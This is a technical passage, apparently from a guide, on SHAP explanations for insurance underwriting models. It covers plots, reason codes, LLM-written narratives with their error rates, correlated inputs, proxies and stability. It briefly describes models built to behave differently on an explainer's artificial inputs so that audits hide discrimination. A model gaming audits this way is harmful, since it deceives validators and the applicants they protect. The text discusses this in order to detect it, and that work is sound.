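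Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in real data in *Explainable AI for Trees*, where they trained boosted trees on 79 inputs to predict deaths over twenty years among 14,407 Americans. Many medical tests had a low average importance but a long tail of dots to the right, for the few people whose results greatly raised their predicted risk. There were no matching tails to the left, because abnormal results can make an early death much more likely, while no result raised the chance of an unusually long life as much.

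The colours are little help with inputs such as occupation, whose categories have no natural order. In *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial that uses bank marketing data, the most important input was how the bank had contacted a customer, but the beeswarm plot drew its dots in grey, so readers could not tell whether mobile or landline calls raised the score. Underwriters would have the same trouble telling which occupations the model treats as dangerous.

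An underwriter can answer that question with a dependence plot, which shows one input at a time. The horizontal axis shows the input's value, the vertical axis shows its SHAP value, and each dot is again an applicant. The underwriter can compare the plot's shape with the company's rating manual, for example by checking where the SHAP value for BMI starts to rise and whether it also rises for severely underweight applicants.

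The vertical spread of the dots also shows interactions between features. If two applicants have the same blood pressure but different SHAP values for it, the model is combining blood pressure with something else. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, a reading of 180 mmHg raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Tan found a similar interaction in the claims data, where the contribution of BMI rose gradually for non-smokers but jumped at a BMI of about 30 for smokers. A plot of only the average effect of BMI would hide this difference.

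A cohort view splits the applicants into groups and compares their summaries. The SHAP software can draw separate importance bars for men and women, for instance, or form groups automatically. Grouping applicants by diagnosis would solve the problem of the rare condition, because its average importance among applicants who have it is 3.0.

Validators need to be careful with signs because the example in the manual averages absolute values, so its bars show the size of an effect but not its direction. If an input added 0.3 to every woman's score and subtracted 0.3 from every man's, the bars for both groups would be 0.3 and the model would appear to treat them equally. Averaging the signed SHAP values within each group would show the difference.

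### What a single file cannot reveal

Suppose living in a certain region adds 0.3 to an applicant's log-odds of a decline. On one file, this appears as a small bar below those for HbA1c and BMI, and the reviewer has little reason to object. But if every file from the region has the same bar, the model multiplies the odds of a decline by 1.35 for everyone who lives there. At the base value, this raises the probability from about 12% to 15%, or about 35 more declines per 1,000 applicants if the probabilities are accurate.

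A reviewer could not discover this from one file, however carefully they read it. Even a reviewer who remembered hundreds of files might miss it, because the insurer may send only recommended declines for review, and the comparison also requires the applicants whom the model accepted.

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Partway through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap. When they used SHAP to divide the error, instead of the prediction, among the inputs, the share belonging to room 6 changed sharply at the swap. They also used this method to find a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's records that had affected the input for general anaesthesia.

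An insurer could monitor its model in this way, but only against known answers, which in underwriting are either fallible or slow to arrive.

### The reviewer's screen and its reason codes

A reviewer's screen typically shows the recommendation, the score, the applicant's inputs, the largest contributions and some reason codes. Reason codes are short phrases, such as "raised blood sugar", that software derives from the largest contributions. The table shows data that might underlie such a screen for an invented applicant with 20 inputs and a base value of −2.0.

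| Input | Value | Contribution | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 8.1% | +1.1 | Raised blood sugar |
| BMI | 36 | +0.7 | High body-mass index |
| Systolic blood pressure | 158 mmHg | +0.5 | Raised blood pressure |
| Smoking | Never | −0.4 | – |
| 16 other inputs | Various | +0.1 each | – |

The score is 1.5, or an 82% probability of a decline. The four named inputs alone would move the score from −2.0 to −0.1, or about 48%. The other sixteen inputs turn a borderline case into a fairly clear decline, though none of them would catch a reviewer's attention. A reviewer whose screen showed only the top four could not explain the score and might look for the mistake in the wrong place.

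The waterfall plot partly avoids this problem. It has ten rows by default. When there are more inputs than rows, SHAP groups the smallest contributions into one row, so the bars still add up to the score. However, the grouped row can hide opposite effects. A total of zero might come from sixteen negligible contributions or from several moderate ones that cancel out.

Grouping related inputs would often be more useful. If eight of the sixteen inputs were liver and kidney tests, their contributions would add up to +0.8, the second-largest entry on the screen. The reviewer would then know to look at the laboratory report.

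Reason codes can leave out evidence in the applicant's favour as well as the smaller inputs. In *Interpretation Methods for Black-Box Machine Learning Models in Insurance Rating-Type Applications* (2020), Taylor, Menon and colleagues, from the US insurer State Farm and the software company SAS, derive codes from a boosted-tree pricing model trained on simulated car insurance data. They use the four inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, meaning those that raised the customer's premium most. This makes sense for a customer who wants to know why the price is high, but a reviewer also needs to see what lowered it. Codes chosen this way would never mention that the applicant in the table has never smoked.

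The codes also don't show how an applicant could get a better result. To advise customers, Taylor and colleagues add LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate how it responds to small changes in the inputs. In their example, a customer learns that owning the car for longer would probably lower the premium. Such advice describes the pricing model, not the causes of accidents. It would be riskier in health underwriting, where a customer might take it as medical advice.

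### Explanations written by language models

Some developers now have a large language model turn SHAP values into a few paragraphs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a typical method. Software computes the SHAP values and ranks them by size. It then writes a prompt that explains the data and the meaning of SHAP values, lists the person's inputs beside typical values for accepted applicants, and gives the predicted probability and the decision threshold. The prompt ends with the three largest SHAP values and instructions on content and style.

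People tend to like SHAP explanations that include text. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) tested explanations of a liver disease model on five laypeople and two doctors, who rated how well they felt they understood them on a five-point scale. The laypeople's rating rose from 1.55 with SHAP charts alone to 3.28 with tailored text added. The doctors' rating rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2, and they asked for short texts. *NEURON* (2026) reports another clinical test, in which generated texts scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.56 for SHAP values alone. The texts covered inputs that accounted for about 94% of the total SHAP contributions. However, seven people is a very small sample, and their ratings don't show whether they understood the explanations. The 94% figure also doesn't show whether the texts described each input correctly.

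Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. To test the explanations' accuracy, they used another language model to extract the claims from each one and compared those claims with the SHAP values. The table shows how often the explanations correctly stated an input's value, the direction of its effect and its place in the ranking.

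| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Each text had three main inputs to explain, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of nearly one input per text wrong on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such an error in at most about one text in 24. These figures come from other fields and cannot be applied to underwriting, but the gap between the models is large enough that an insurer should test the exact model it plans to use.

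The kind of error matters even more than the number of errors. In 86% of the cases where the text gave the wrong direction for an input's effect, it presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the error affected women more often.

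For a reviewer, this could defeat the purpose of the explanation. Suppose an underwriting model has wrongly learned that a previous heart attack lowers the risk. The SHAP value for that feature would be negative, giving an underwriter who saw it good reason to distrust the recommendation. A language model that "corrected" the direction to match medical knowledge would hide the error and make a faulty model look sensible.

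Language models can also add facts. When all three main inputs favoured a student, explanations from two of the language models included made-up difficulties to justify the decision, and described past struggles to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini's explanations sometimes gave a student's poor health as a cause, although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used health. In the liver example from Dwiyanti and colleagues, the text described a high enzyme level as "possibly due to alcohol use", but the model's data contained only laboratory results and demographic details. The suggestion is medically reasonable, but it could lead an underwriter to apply a loading for drinking that nobody had established.

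Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes mistook the base value in SHAP charts for the applicant's prediction, so they added definitions of both to the prompt.

Automated checks can remove many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 generated texts, including 20 about diabetes and 20 about strokes. They deliberately chose the worst of four batches, in which 31 texts contained an error. A language model extracted each text's claims, ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model rewrote the text wherever the two disagreed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the extraction and the rewriting, three faulty texts remained.

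The checking model sometimes misread a correct text and reported an error that was not there. When He and Martens added a step to make the writing flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets. All these checks also assume the SHAP values are correct, so a text can pass while explaining a bad recommendation.

An insurer that needs only a few sentences per case could use ordinary code to insert the inputs, values and directions into fixed phrases. The text would be duller, but it would not contain reversed signs or invented details such as a drinking habit. Doctors in the small liver study preferred brief explanations, and underwriters, who also know the medical terms, may well prefer them too.

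## When inputs are correlated

SHAP software fills in a value for every input that it treats as unknown, and someone has to decide which values are reasonable. Sarpong and Commey note that the two main ways of choosing them are guaranteed to agree only when all inputs are independent of one another. The inputs in an application file are not independent. An applicant's BMI is calculated from height and weight, blood pressure tends to rise with age, and the answer to a question about smoking usually matches the laboratory test for it.

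### Three ways to fill in an unknown input

Interventional SHAP keeps the applicant's known values and borrows the rest from the background data. For a set S of known inputs,

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where x_S stands for the applicant's known values, X_rest for the remaining values of a randomly drawn background applicant, and E for the average. The software runs the model once for each background applicant and averages the scores. All the borrowed values in one run come from the same person, so they fit each other, but they need not fit the applicant. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study of fraud review, also list a variant that draws every unknown input separately, so that even the borrowed values may clash.

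Conditional SHAP uses only values that are likely given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average score of people who share the applicant's known values. If the known weight is 130 kg, the software fills in BMI from people of about that weight. But hardly anyone in the data shares several exact values with the applicant, so a statistician has to model how the inputs vary together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every combination of known inputs.

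Path-dependent SHAP is the version of TreeSHAP from the leaf-by-leaf example, which relies on training counts stored in the tree. It starts at the top of each tree and applies one of two rules at every split:

- if the split's input is known, v(S) = v(S) in the branch that the applicant takes
- if it is unknown, v(S) = (n_left / n) · v_left(S) + (n_right / n) · v_right(S)

Here n is the number of training applicants who reached the split, and n_left and n_right are the numbers who went each way.

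Researchers also call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational". The confusion between the two dates from 2017, when Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They defined SHAP values conditionally, but their Kernel SHAP method assumes independent inputs and so computes the interventional version.

### A smoking test and a smoking question

Insurers test applicants for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, to find out whether they smoke. Suppose a file contains the test result (x₁) and the applicant's statement about smoking (x₂), each coded 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. In the insurer's data the two always agree, and 20% of applicants smoke.

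Three possible models are x₁, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. All three give every smoker a score of 1 and every non-smoker a score of 0, so no test on these applicants could tell them apart. The base value is 0.2, so a smoker's SHAP values must add up to 0.8.

For the model 2x₁ − x₂, the interventional score is 0.2 when neither input is known, 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 when only the test is known, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 when only the statement is known, and 1 when both are known. In either order, the test adds 1.6 and the statement subtracts 0.8. In the conditional calculation, either input reveals that the applicant smokes, so the score is 1 as soon as one of them is known. The first input adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages 0.4 over the two orders.

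| Model | Interventional: test | Interventional: statement | Conditional: test | Conditional: statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The −0.8 in the last row would puzzle underwriters, since it suggests that admitting to smoking helps the application. It arises because, when only the test is known, the software combines the smoker's positive test with statements from background applicants, 80% of whom are non-smokers. The model scores a positive test with a "non-smoker" statement at 2, although no such case appeared in its training data.

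*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022), a survey for the insurance industry, describes the same problem in permutation importance, a different method that shuffles one input among applicants. Shuffling can produce a man who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kg. Such impossible combinations are almost unavoidable when the insurer calculates some inputs from others. If the file contains height, weight and BMI, and the software takes only the BMI from another applicant, the three figures will rarely be consistent. A boosted-tree model will still score the resulting applicant, but the leaves it uses may contain training applicants who have little in common with this one.

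The conditional version has the opposite fault. In the first row, it gives the applicant's statement 0.4 although the model x₁ doesn't use it. If a reviewer corrects a clerk's error in entering the statement, the bar suggests that the score should fall, but the score doesn't change.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this fault in health data close to what life insurers use. They trained a linear model on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out BMI. They then included BMI among the inputs to be explained. Interventional SHAP gave it no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the shares of the other inputs, because BMI is correlated with them.

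One complication in the smoking example favours the interventional version. A positive test from an applicant who claims to be a non-smoker is rare, but the insurer runs the test to find such cases. The first applicant who lies about smoking will get a score of 1 from the model x₁, 0.5 from the second model and 2 from the third. A validator can see from the interventional SHAP values that the models differ, but not from the conditional values, which are identical in all three rows.

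### True to the model or true to the data

The strongest case for interventional values comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the software. A smoker's test and statement have a common cause, and nobody can change one independently of the other. But the numbers entered for them can be changed separately, and each is a cause of the score. An explanation of the software should therefore show what happens when some inputs are set to the applicant's values and the others vary as they normally do, which leads to the interventional formula. They argue that Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity, although Lundberg and Lee regarded it as an approximation, and that trying to improve it with conditional averages is a mistake.

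This also lets them respond to the objection about impossible applicants. The software can process data for a two-metre man who weighs 30 kg even if no such man exists, and the result still describes how the software behaves.

Kumar and colleagues do not think this is enough. A model learns from real applicants, and how it extrapolates to other inputs is irrelevant to why a real person got their score. They also describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. An insurer that checks a vendor's model only with interventional SHAP has some reason to worry about this kind of manipulation.

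Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They treat v(S) as a prediction of the applicant's score from partial information, and the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. By that standard, filling in values as if the inputs were independent can give badly wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

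Kumar and colleagues describe an argument, which they trace to Adler and colleagues, for giving credit to an input the model never uses. If a person's postcode lets you predict their ethnicity, and ethnicity affects the score, then postcode carries information about the score and an explanation should reflect that. This is a reasonable argument for someone investigating discrimination, but it does not help the reviewer who corrected the smoking statement and saw no change.

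Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg, argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. They compared the two versions on loans, where a rejected applicant wants to know how the bank's model works. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value and replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model was a logistic regression. In that kind of model, setting one input to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could have lowered them more. The evidence also comes from credit, not insurance underwriting.

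The purpose of their second comparison was to learn about biology. They simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. However, interventional SHAP did about as well after they switched to a regression that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

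Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still describes the debate as ongoing.

For an underwriting reviewer, the interventional version seems the better starting point. The reviewer has to decide whether to trust this model's recommendation on this file, and can only correct inputs that the model reads. A medical researcher who wants to know which conditions predict early death might prefer conditional values. The insurer still has to protect the reviewer from oddities such as the −0.8 through the way it builds the inputs and displays the results.

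*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option for people willing to state which inputs cause which. It separates an input's direct effect on the score from its indirect effect through other inputs. Interventional SHAP leaves out the indirect effect. If obesity raises blood pressure and both raise the score, the causal version credits BMI with part of what interventional SHAP assigns to blood pressure. It would change nothing in the smoking example, because the test and the statement both result from actual smoking, and causal values equal interventional ones for two inputs with a common cause. Using the method to produce a chart would also take a lot of work, because insurers would have to agree on a causal diagram for dozens of medical inputs.

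### Equivalent trees with different explanations

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that path-dependent SHAP is neither conditional nor interventional, however large the training data, although it looks like a compromise between the two and Kumar and colleagues classed it as conditional. Its values can differ even between two trees that give every applicant the same score.

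Filom and colleagues' example uses abstract inputs, so the labels here are invented. A model covers applicants with diabetes, of whom 33% take only insulin, 39% take only tablets, 1% take both and 27% take neither. The model gives a score of 2.03 to everyone on insulin, 2 to people on tablets alone and 1 to people on neither. Two different trees produce these scores. One splits on insulin first and then, for people not on insulin, on tablets. The other splits on tablets first and then on insulin. The table shows the SHAP values for an applicant who takes neither medicine, calculated from the paper's figures. The values in each row add up to −0.740, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the base value of 1.740.

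| Version | Tablets | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about insulin first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about tablets first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

A reviewer using the first tree would conclude that the absence of tablets mattered about twice as much as the absence of insulin, but with the second tree, insulin would have the longer bar.

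The reason is the order of the questions. Suppose the software has data showing that the applicant takes no tablets but has no data on insulin. If the tree's first question is about insulin, the software averages over both answers, using the share of all applicants who take insulin, 34%. This gives the interventional score, 1.350. If the first question is about tablets, the software follows the "no tablets" branch and averages using the share there, where 33 of every 60 applicants take insulin. This gives the conditional score, 1.567. When the software has data on insulin but not tablets, the insulin-first tree gives the conditional score and the tablets-first tree gives the interventional one. Each tree therefore mixes the two approaches, and the mixture depends on which question comes first.

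Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees score almost equally on the usual measures of a good first split. Training could therefore easily produce either tree. Because a boosted model adds up many trees, some of these differences may cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

An insurer may be using path-dependent SHAP without having chosen it. XGBoost's own function computes this version, and Wettenstein and colleagues say it is the most widely used because it is fast. The shap package offers both path-dependent and interventional SHAP for trees. Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that interventional was the default, but a new release can change the default. Janzing and colleagues had already noted a change to the package's tree explainer in 2019. The insurer should set the "feature_perturbation" option explicitly and record the choice with each explanation, just as Sarpong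 and Commey ask researchers to report it when they publish SHAP values.

### Grouping, dropping and adding up

The easiest remedy is to add up the SHAP values of closely related inputs and show the total. In the smoking example, the test and the statement together contribute 0.8 in all three models, under both versions. The results differed only in how they divided the 0.8 between the two inputs, which matters little to a reviewer who wants to know how much smoking counted.

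Adding up the values afterwards does not always work, because a duplicate input can change what SHAP assigns to other inputs. Kumar and colleagues give formulas for conditional values when the data contain an exact copy of an input. The formulas apply to the earlier applicant with high HbA1c and high BMI if age is left out and the earlier scores are treated as conditional averages. Suppose the file records the same HbA1c result twice, once from the laboratory and once from the doctor's statement.

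| | HbA1c, laboratory | HbA1c, doctor | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded once | 1.30 | – | 0.90 |
| Recorded twice | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.07 |

Recording HbA1c twice makes BMI's bar the longest instead of HbA1c's. The two HbA1c bars add up to only about 1.13, less than the original 1.30. With two copies, HbA1c is more likely to be added before BMI in the orderings that SHAP averages over, so BMI gets more of the credit for the interaction between them.

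The solution is to form the groups before calculating the SHAP values. If the software treats the two HbA1c records as a single player, together they get 1.30 and BMI gets 0.90, however many copies there are. Insurers that also want a figure for each input can use the Owen value, which Filom and colleagues also describe. It puts the groups in random order, and the inputs in random order within each group, so each group's total stays the same and only the split among its inputs can vary. Aas and colleagues likewise propose explaining a prediction by groups of dependent inputs.

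Grouping also reduces the number of impossible applicants, as long as the software takes each group's values from one person. Height, weight and BMI would then always match. But the software still ignores correlations between groups, so it could give a 25-year-old somebody else's thirty-year history of heart disease.

A group total can hide a contradiction between its inputs, which is important in underwriting. Take the model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and an applicant who tests positive but claims not to smoke. The interventional values are +0.4 for the test and −0.1 for the statement, so the screen would show +0.3 for smoking, less than half of what an honest smoker gets. The reviewer should be looking at the contradiction, so the screen needs to show the actual values beside the total and let the reviewer open the group.

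Dropping duplicates before training is cleaner, because the model then has only one input to use and SHAP doesn't have to divide credit between copies. It suits inputs that repeat each other by definition, such as a weight recorded in both kilograms and pounds. There is some evidence from credit scoring that models can perform well without many of their inputs. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used SHAP to choose ten inputs from a loan dataset, a cut of 88.5%. Simpler models trained on those ten performed about as well as XGBoost with all the inputs. They also recommend checking for correlations and consulting experts. The result may not hold in underwriting, where a rare diagnosis can decide a case and an input that looks redundant for most people may be important for a few.

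The smoking statement duplicates the test result for every honest applicant, so a correlation check would suggest dropping it, but the model could then no longer detect a lie. A better option may be to replace the statement with an input that records whether it contradicts the test. More generally, Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding a model's inputs to be as independent as possible. The interventional and conditional versions would then largely agree. Rebuilding inputs takes more work than changing a chart, and it requires someone who understands both the medicine and the data.

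### Proxies for sex and ethnicity

A model's scores can depend on sex or ethnicity even if the insurer leaves it out of the model, because other inputs are correlated with it and can carry its effect. These inputs are called proxies. Kumar and colleagues give the classic example of redlining, in which lenders refused people in certain neighbourhoods and thereby refused particular ethnic groups.

The risk is greater for a model like the one from Lloyd's, which learned to copy past underwriters. Suppose those underwriters declined women more often than men in the same health. The insurer removes sex from the data, but 60% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants work part-time. Part-time work now helps predict the old decisions even if it has nothing to do with health, and the model learns to add 0.5 to the log-odds of a decline for applicants who work part-time.

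If the background data has equal numbers of men and women, a woman and a man who both work part-time will each see a bar of about +0.33 for part-time work. Neither will see a bar for sex, because sex is not one of the model's inputs. The explanation is correct, but neither the reviewer nor the applicant could tell from it that women are worse off.

The decisions do differ by sex. If every applicant's log-odds of a decline are −2.0 apart from the effect of part-time work, the model gives full-time workers a 12% probability of a decline and part-time workers 18%. If those probabilities are accurate, the insurer declines about 157 of every 1,000 women and 126 of every 1,000 men.

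Real proxies are usually harder to spot than this one. The same difference could come from twenty inputs, such as occupation, height, medicines and region, that each add a little. None of them would look suspicious in a whole-model summary. Trees can also combine inputs that reveal little about sex separately but a good deal together.

Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to look for such effects, because it can credit an input outside the model, as it did with BMI. If a validator adds sex to the calculation in the part-time example, a woman who works part-time gets about +0.06 for sex and a man who works part-time gets −0.06. These figures could alert the validator to a link between sex and the scores, but they would mislead a reviewer, because the model treats the two people identically. Their size also depends on which other inputs the validator includes. Kumar and colleagues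 point out that if a harmless input is perfectly correlated with a sensitive one, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers, depending on whether the harmless input counts as a separate player.

Another, more practical objection is that the validator needs to know each applicant's sex to include it in a conditional calculation. With that information, the insurer can directly compare how many men and women the model declines, how large their loadings are and how often reviewers override the recommendation in each group. Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

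Comparing decisions has another advantage over comparing SHAP values, which describe scores. A small difference in average scores can affect many recommendations if many applicants are close to the point where the recommendation changes, but hardly any if few are. The insurer should also compare mistakes, using cases where it has a second opinion based on fuller evidence. It can check whether, among applicants who deserved standard terms on that evidence, the model loaded or declined a larger share of women than men. A gap in decline rates alone could reflect a real difference in health, and whether the law permits it is a separate question.

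Many insurers do not record ethnicity. To find out whether the model declines one ethnic group more often than another, they may have to ask a sample of applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily, or estimate it from names and addresses. Both methods introduce errors, but without any ethnicity data an insurer cannot make the comparison.

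## Why the same decision can get different explanations

If an applicant complains about a refusal, the insurer may explain it again, and the second explanation can name a different main reason even though the application and the recommendation are the same. The cause may be random sampling in the software that computes the SHAP values, different background data, retraining, a different type of model, or a small change to the inputs. The table shows which of these causes remain when an insurer uses TreeSHAP on an unchanged boosted-tree model.

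| Source of variation | Does it remain with TreeSHAP on a fixed boosted model? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | No. TreeSHAP computes exact values. |
| Background data | Yes for interventional SHAP. The path-dependent version uses counts stored in the trees, so it stays the same. |
| Retraining | Only when the insurer replaces the model |
| Type of model | Only when the insurer replaces the model |
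| Small changes to the inputs | Yes |

### The comparison group

Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a decline for each year of age, and age has no other effect. An applicant's SHAP value for age is then 0.04 times the difference between their age and the average age in the background data. A 58-year-old gets:

- against all applicants (mean age 45): 0.04 × (58 − 45) = +0.52
- against referred cases (mean age 61): 0.04 × (58 − 61) = −0.12

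Age counts against this applicant on one screen and in their favour on the other, although the model and the score are the same. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the applicant with everyone who applies and the second with only the cases referred to an underwriter. The referred cases are on average 16 years older, which raises the base value by 0.64 and lowers the age bar by the same amount, to −0.12. A reviewer who doesn't know which group the software used could easily take the −0.12 to mean that the model scores 58 as a low-risk age.

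An insurer could end up with the wrong comparison group by accident, for instance if a developer takes the background data from a convenient folder of referred files. Applicants accepted at the standard premium might be the most natural choice, because underwriters already think of a loading as a departure from standard. The screen should name the group used for each explanation.

A small random sample from the right group also adds some noise. If applicants' ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, the average age in a sample of 100 is typically off by about 1.4 years, which moves the age bar by about 0.06. With 1,600 applicants, the typical error falls to 0.35 years, or 0.014 on the bar. An error of 0.06 hardly matters for a bar of 0.52, but it can reverse the order of two inputs whose bars are nearly equal.

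### Five explanations of one prediction

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of noise affects rankings. They explained each prediction five times with the same trained model, using 100 background rows in each run. They used Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which adds inputs in randomly chosen orders. The tests covered four datasets (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes) and five types of model (decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network).

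The table shows how often the top-ranked input changed with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn background rows. The figures are for FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks.

| Dataset | People explained | Two runs had different top inputs | The five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

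Hwang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for XGBoost, and they found that neural networks often varied more than other models, so the 42.9% figure is a poor guide to boosted trees. None of the data comes from insurance underwriting.

They also did not test exact TreeSHAP, because they wanted to explain all five model types in the same way. *The best way to select features?* (2020) describes TreeSHAP's rankings as deterministic. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and found no variation.

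Even so, the results matter to insurers that use interventional TreeSHAP. Kernel SHAP was allowed to try all 1,024 combinations of known and unknown values for the ten inputs in Give Me Some Credit, so the changes in the top input probably came from the choice of background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP would have the same weakness if the software drew 100 new background rows for each explanation. In the experiment, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three inputs from 49% to 19%.

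Explanations can vary even when the model is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions of at least 90% or at most 10% with predictions between 40% and 60%. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of the confident ones varied as much or more for several types of model, possibly because many contributions were small and close together, so slight changes reordered them. In underwriting, this might happen with a healthy applicant who has nothing remarkable on file, for whom the ranking hardly matters.

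Explanations can also differ when the ranking does matter. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no input made the top three in more than three of the five runs. The amount of credit requested ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant in that dataset had three inputs that made the top three in at least four runs.

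Explanations can agree from run to run and still differ from those based on all the training data. K-means, a clustering method, condenses the training data into representative rows, and using these as background rows made explanations vary much less between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the k-means explanations had different top three features from the full-data explanations. For the single decision tree, the figure was 89% with k-means and 6% with random samples. An insurer that checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have preferred the k-means explanations.

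### Retraining and interchangeable inputs

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the trees can use either one, and small differences in training determine which they use more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on breast cancer data. Two measurements of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the whole-model ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly unequal importance, swapped places in only 2%. Rankings are therefore least stable when inputs are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

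Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such inputs can simultaneously match the model it explains, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If two equally good models rank the inputs in opposite orders, the explanation's ranking must change with the model to match it. An insurer can accept these changes or report the inputs as tied.

To see what this could mean for individuals, they also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income and trained 25 XGBoost models. Of the 6,602 applicants denied a loan, 43.2% had a different top reason depending on which model was used. They built the simulation to contain interchangeable inputs, so this is not an estimate for real lenders. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance. Underwriting files probably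 contain both kinds of pair. Weight and BMI may be nearly interchangeable, while age and blood pressure are correlated but give different information about the applicant.

Fixing the random seed, the number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable, does not prevent such changes, because insurers retrain models when they have new data, and new data alone is enough to cause them. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 of 435 pairs of inputs were unstable, meaning they swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept the data fixed and let XGBoost use a random part of it for each tree, 67 pairs were unstable.

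Changing only the seed can also make explanations look more stable than they are. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produced identical rankings with every seed when each tree used all the rows and inputs, which is XGBoost's default. Their sample code changes the seed but keeps that default, so an insurer that copied it could train 25 copies of one model and conclude that its explanations were perfectly stable.

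In credit data, the top and bottom of a SHAP feature ranking tend to be more stable than the middle. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and an indicator for an eight-month payment delay ranked last in all 100. In the middle, one indicator of repayment status took 25 different ranks, between 15th and 61st. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.9775, so a validator who saw only that figure would miss the movement in the middle.

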